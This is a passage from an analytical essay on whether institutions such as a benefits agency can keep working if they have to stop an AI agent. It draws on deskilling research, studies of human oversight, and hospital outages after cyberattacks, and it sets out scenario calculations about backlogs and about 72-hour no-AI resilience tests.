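| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
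|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The software also didn't improve those doctors' results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which is too few to show much. It is reasonable to suspect that routine use of AI can weaken skills within months, but nobody has shown that it usually does.

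People who learn a job with AI may be less able to take over from it than those who already knew the job, because they may never acquire the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils who could use an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those with no AI, but 17% worse in the exam, which they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this harm.

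Training with AI doesn't always leave people worse off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with detection software later did better colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, though it compared only six doctors. This may be because the software points to something the doctor then has to examine, whereas a chatbot that supplies the answer leaves the pupil with nothing to work out. An agent that drafts whole benefits decisions is closer to the chatbot.

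### Having the last word without the means to use it

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions, which gives that person formal authority. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some protect an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm's advice, and some call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that most of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the research doesn't support. People tend to follow faulty advice and are poor at judging when to override it. He argues that the policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use.

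Suppose a benefits agency says that a caseworker makes the final decision on every refusal. Its AI agent refuses 2,000 claims a day, and ten caseworkers review them. Working seven and a half hours a day, each caseworker has two and a quarter minutes per refusal, but deciding a claim normally takes 18 minutes. Spending that long on every refusal would take 80 caseworkers. Although the ten caseworkers are allowed to overturn any refusal, they have time to correct very few of the agent's mistakes.

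People who take over from an automated system may also take the blame when it fails. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her analogy the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Air France 447 is one of her examples, since public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on the design that had left them unprepared.

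Sometimes the person blamed did have some control. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and brake if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators also criticised Uber, which had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking and did little to check that its drivers were paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly.

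Human oversight can work under better conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a risk score calculated by a computer. A technical fault made some of these scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores the staff had seen with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. The staff had their own information from the call and the family's records, and screening calls was already their job.

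This doesn't refute Green, who would accept human oversight where an agency can show evidence that it works. He wants agencies to produce that evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit it for public approval. But this does suggest that the benefits agency should give reviewers the original claim as well as the agent's summary, enough time to read it, and permission to disagree without having to justify every delay.

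### What can replace the agent?

A fallback doesn't have to be fully manual, but each alternative has its own requirements and can fail for some of the same reasons as the system it replaces.

| Fallback | What it needs | Failures it may share with the stopped system |
|---|---|---|
| Manual work | Enough practised staff, readable records, current guidance | Login or database faults; a misreading that staff picked up from the agent |
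| Simple rules | A rule written and approved beforehand, and a way to correct its mistakes | Wrong or missing data |
| An earlier or weaker model | A supplier that still runs it, and instructions tested on it | The supplier, the data centre, stolen keys, many of the same errors |
| Another supplier | A contract, converted data, spare capacity | A shared cloud provider or underlying model; similar errors |
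| Reduced service | A decision about what to do first and what to leave | Few technical ones, but some people go without |

An earlier model is the quickest replacement, because the program around it can stay the same. Perez notes that switching to a backup system or earlier version is among the measures the AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring. But if the agency stops its agent because someone has stolen its keys, an older model that uses the same keys is no safer. A model that predates the change in the housing rules may also apply the old rule.

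A backup model from another supplier may make many of the same mistakes as the model it replaces. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The other supplier also needs enough capacity to take on new customers. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was a mild test of this, because the model was only three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. If a supplier lost all its models after thousands of firms had built them into their work, its rivals might not be able to serve them all. Contracts and data formats can delay the switch further.

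Simple rules have the least in common with an AI model, since a person can read the whole rule and see what it will do. They suit cases where one kind of mistake is much less harmful than the other. For example, a rule that repeats last month's payment to someone whose circumstances haven't changed will sometimes pay the wrong amount, but that is easier to correct than an eviction.

### When hospitals lose their computers

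Hospitals have more experience than most institutions of suddenly losing digital systems, because criminals often encrypt their computers and demand a ransom. In May 2021 such an attack led Ireland's national health service to shut down all its computer systems. Staff went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over a decryption key within a week, but restoring all the servers took about four months.

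A hospital that copes by sending patients elsewhere can create an emergency for its neighbours. In the same month, an attack disabled the systems of a hospital group in San Diego for about four weeks. Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two nearby emergency departments that the attackers hadn't touched. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35%, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled.

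In June 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory tests for London hospitals, slowed the matching of blood for transfusions. Doctors could fall back on the simple rule of using type O blood, which almost anyone can receive safely. This worked, but it used up type O blood much faster than usual, and the national blood service had to appeal for donors. Hospitals also postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

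These outages probably cost lives. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) examined attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 and estimated that, among older patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about three in a hundred to about four in a hundred. Attacks are rare, so the estimate is uncertain.

In one respect, a cyberattack is worse than switching off an AI system, because it also cuts off access to records, while an agency that stops only its AI agent can still read its files. But the nurses and doctors in these hospitals still knew how to do their jobs. An institution that has relied on AI for years may still have its records but few staff who can use them.

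### Three days without the agent

Suppose the benefits agency has let its staff shrink to 40 trained caseworkers by the time it has to stop the agent. By working longer hours and shortening their checks, they each decide 50 claims a day, twice the normal number. They handle 2,000 of the 10,000 claims that arrive each day, so the backlog grows by 8,000 a day and leaves 24,000 people waiting after three days.

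*Triage*, which means sorting cases by urgency, changes who is in this queue but not how long it is. If one claim in ten comes from someone who will otherwise go hungry or lose their home, and claims are decided in random order, 2,400 such people are waiting after three days. If the caseworkers take urgent claims first, they can decide all 1,000 that arrive each day and still have time for 1,000 others.

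However, sorting claims by urgency also takes staff time. If a caseworker spends one minute on each new claim, 10,000 claims take 167 hours, or a full day's work for 22 of the 40 caseworkers. The other 18 can decide only 900 claims, fewer than the number of urgent ones. The agency should therefore ask claimants on the claim form whether their claim is urgent, which takes no staff time. Some people will exaggerate. If a tenth of the non-urgent claimants say their claims are urgent, the caseworkers have 1,900 claims to decide first, which they can still manage. If a fifth do, they have 2,800, and some people with urgent claims will wait behind people whose claims are not urgent.

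The agency might also be able to call back 60 former caseworkers who now have other jobs. They arrive on the second day and, being out of practice, each decide 30 claims a day. That adds 1,800 decisions a day and cuts the backlog after three days to 20,400 claims.

A simple rule helps much more. Suppose half of the claims are renewals from people whose circumstances haven't changed. The agency could pay these people last month's amount until someone can check their claims, which would remove 5,000 claims a day from the queue.

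| Arrangement | Claims waiting after three days |
|---|---|
| 40 caseworkers | 24,000 |
| With 60 reserves from the second day | 20,400 |
| With the renewal rule but no reserves | 9,000 |
| With the renewal rule and reserves | 5,400 |

If 4% of the 15,000 provisional payments made under the rule turn out to be wrong, caseworkers will have 600 to correct, and the agency won't recover all the money. The agency also needs legal authority to make such payments, which it can't get quickly, so it has to write the rule and get it approved while the agent is still working.

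Restarting the agent won't clear the queue straight away. Under the agency's rules, the agent begins again at 500 claims a day. The backlog would still grow by 7,500 claims a day with only the 40 caseworkers, or by 700 a day if the agency also used the reserves and the renewal rule. A fallback therefore has to last considerably longer than the stop, and managers who have planned for three days may feel pressure to restart the agent at full volume before checking it.

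### Should institutions have to prove that they can manage?

Some people who work on AI safety propose that important institutions prove they can run for 72 hours without AI. Assessors would measure how long staff took to get the work under control and how many mistakes they made. The agency's two-day exit test is a smaller version of this.

The law mostly doesn't require that people be able to take over. Perez found that none of the American continuity rules he checked for health data, the electricity grid and banks requires an institution to be able to deliver its service without AI. The EU's AI Act says only that high-risk systems "may" achieve robustness through backup plans. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a defined minimum capacity during an interruption, such as enough staff to triage patients or authorise payments. Regulators would set the minimum for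 each sector and keep their own plan, so that they don't depend on the systems they may order stopped.

Like the exit test, a 72-hour run could reveal problems that don't show up in a written plan. The agency might believe it can call back 60 former caseworkers, then learn that half of them no longer have access to the claims database. It would also see how many mistakes people make when they work at twice their normal speed.

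The 72-hour figure is harder to defend. Ireland's health service needed months to recover, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, while the crew of Air France 447 had only minutes. The period should depend on how soon people come to harm and how long a replacement takes to arrange, so it can't be the same for an airline, a hospital and a benefits office. Three days is probably a reasonable minimum for the benefits office, since it is long enough to exhaust the staff and expose problems that would not show up in a single day.

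The main objection to a full test is the delay it would cause. With 40 caseworkers and no other measures, it would leave 24,000 households waiting. The agency could instead assign four caseworkers to a random tenth of the claims and let the AI agent clear any that remained afterwards. This would delay about 2,400 claims, and caseworkers could handle urgent ones first. The agency would need to check separately whether the telephone lines can cope with everyone at once.

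The larger expense is keeping people who can do the work. Deciding all 10,000 claims by hand, even at the emergency pace, takes 200 caseworkers, 160 more than the agency has. At £40,000 each, the extra staff would cost £6.4 million a year. If the agency has to stop its agent for three days once every four years, that is more than £1,000 for each delay avoided. Giving the 60 reserves two weeks of practice a year would cost about £110,000 annually, or roughly £120 for each delay avoided on the same assumptions. Full manual capacity is therefore hard to justify for most benefits claims, but it may be worth the money where delays could cause deaths.

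An institution can also pass such a test without being ready, because it may choose the date, put its best people on the shift and rehearse the scenario. Rehearsing one problem may not prepare staff for another. The pilots who had practised familiar instrument faults did no better with new ones. Assessors should pick the staff at random and add a problem that nobody has prepared for. A pass also goes out of date as people leave, so a test from two years ago is weak evidence about the current staff.

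If an institution fails the test, it would be more sensible for the regulator to set a date for another one, and forbid the institution to give up any more trained staff until it passes, than to order it to stop using AI at once. An immediate stop would cause the interruption the institution has just shown it can't handle.
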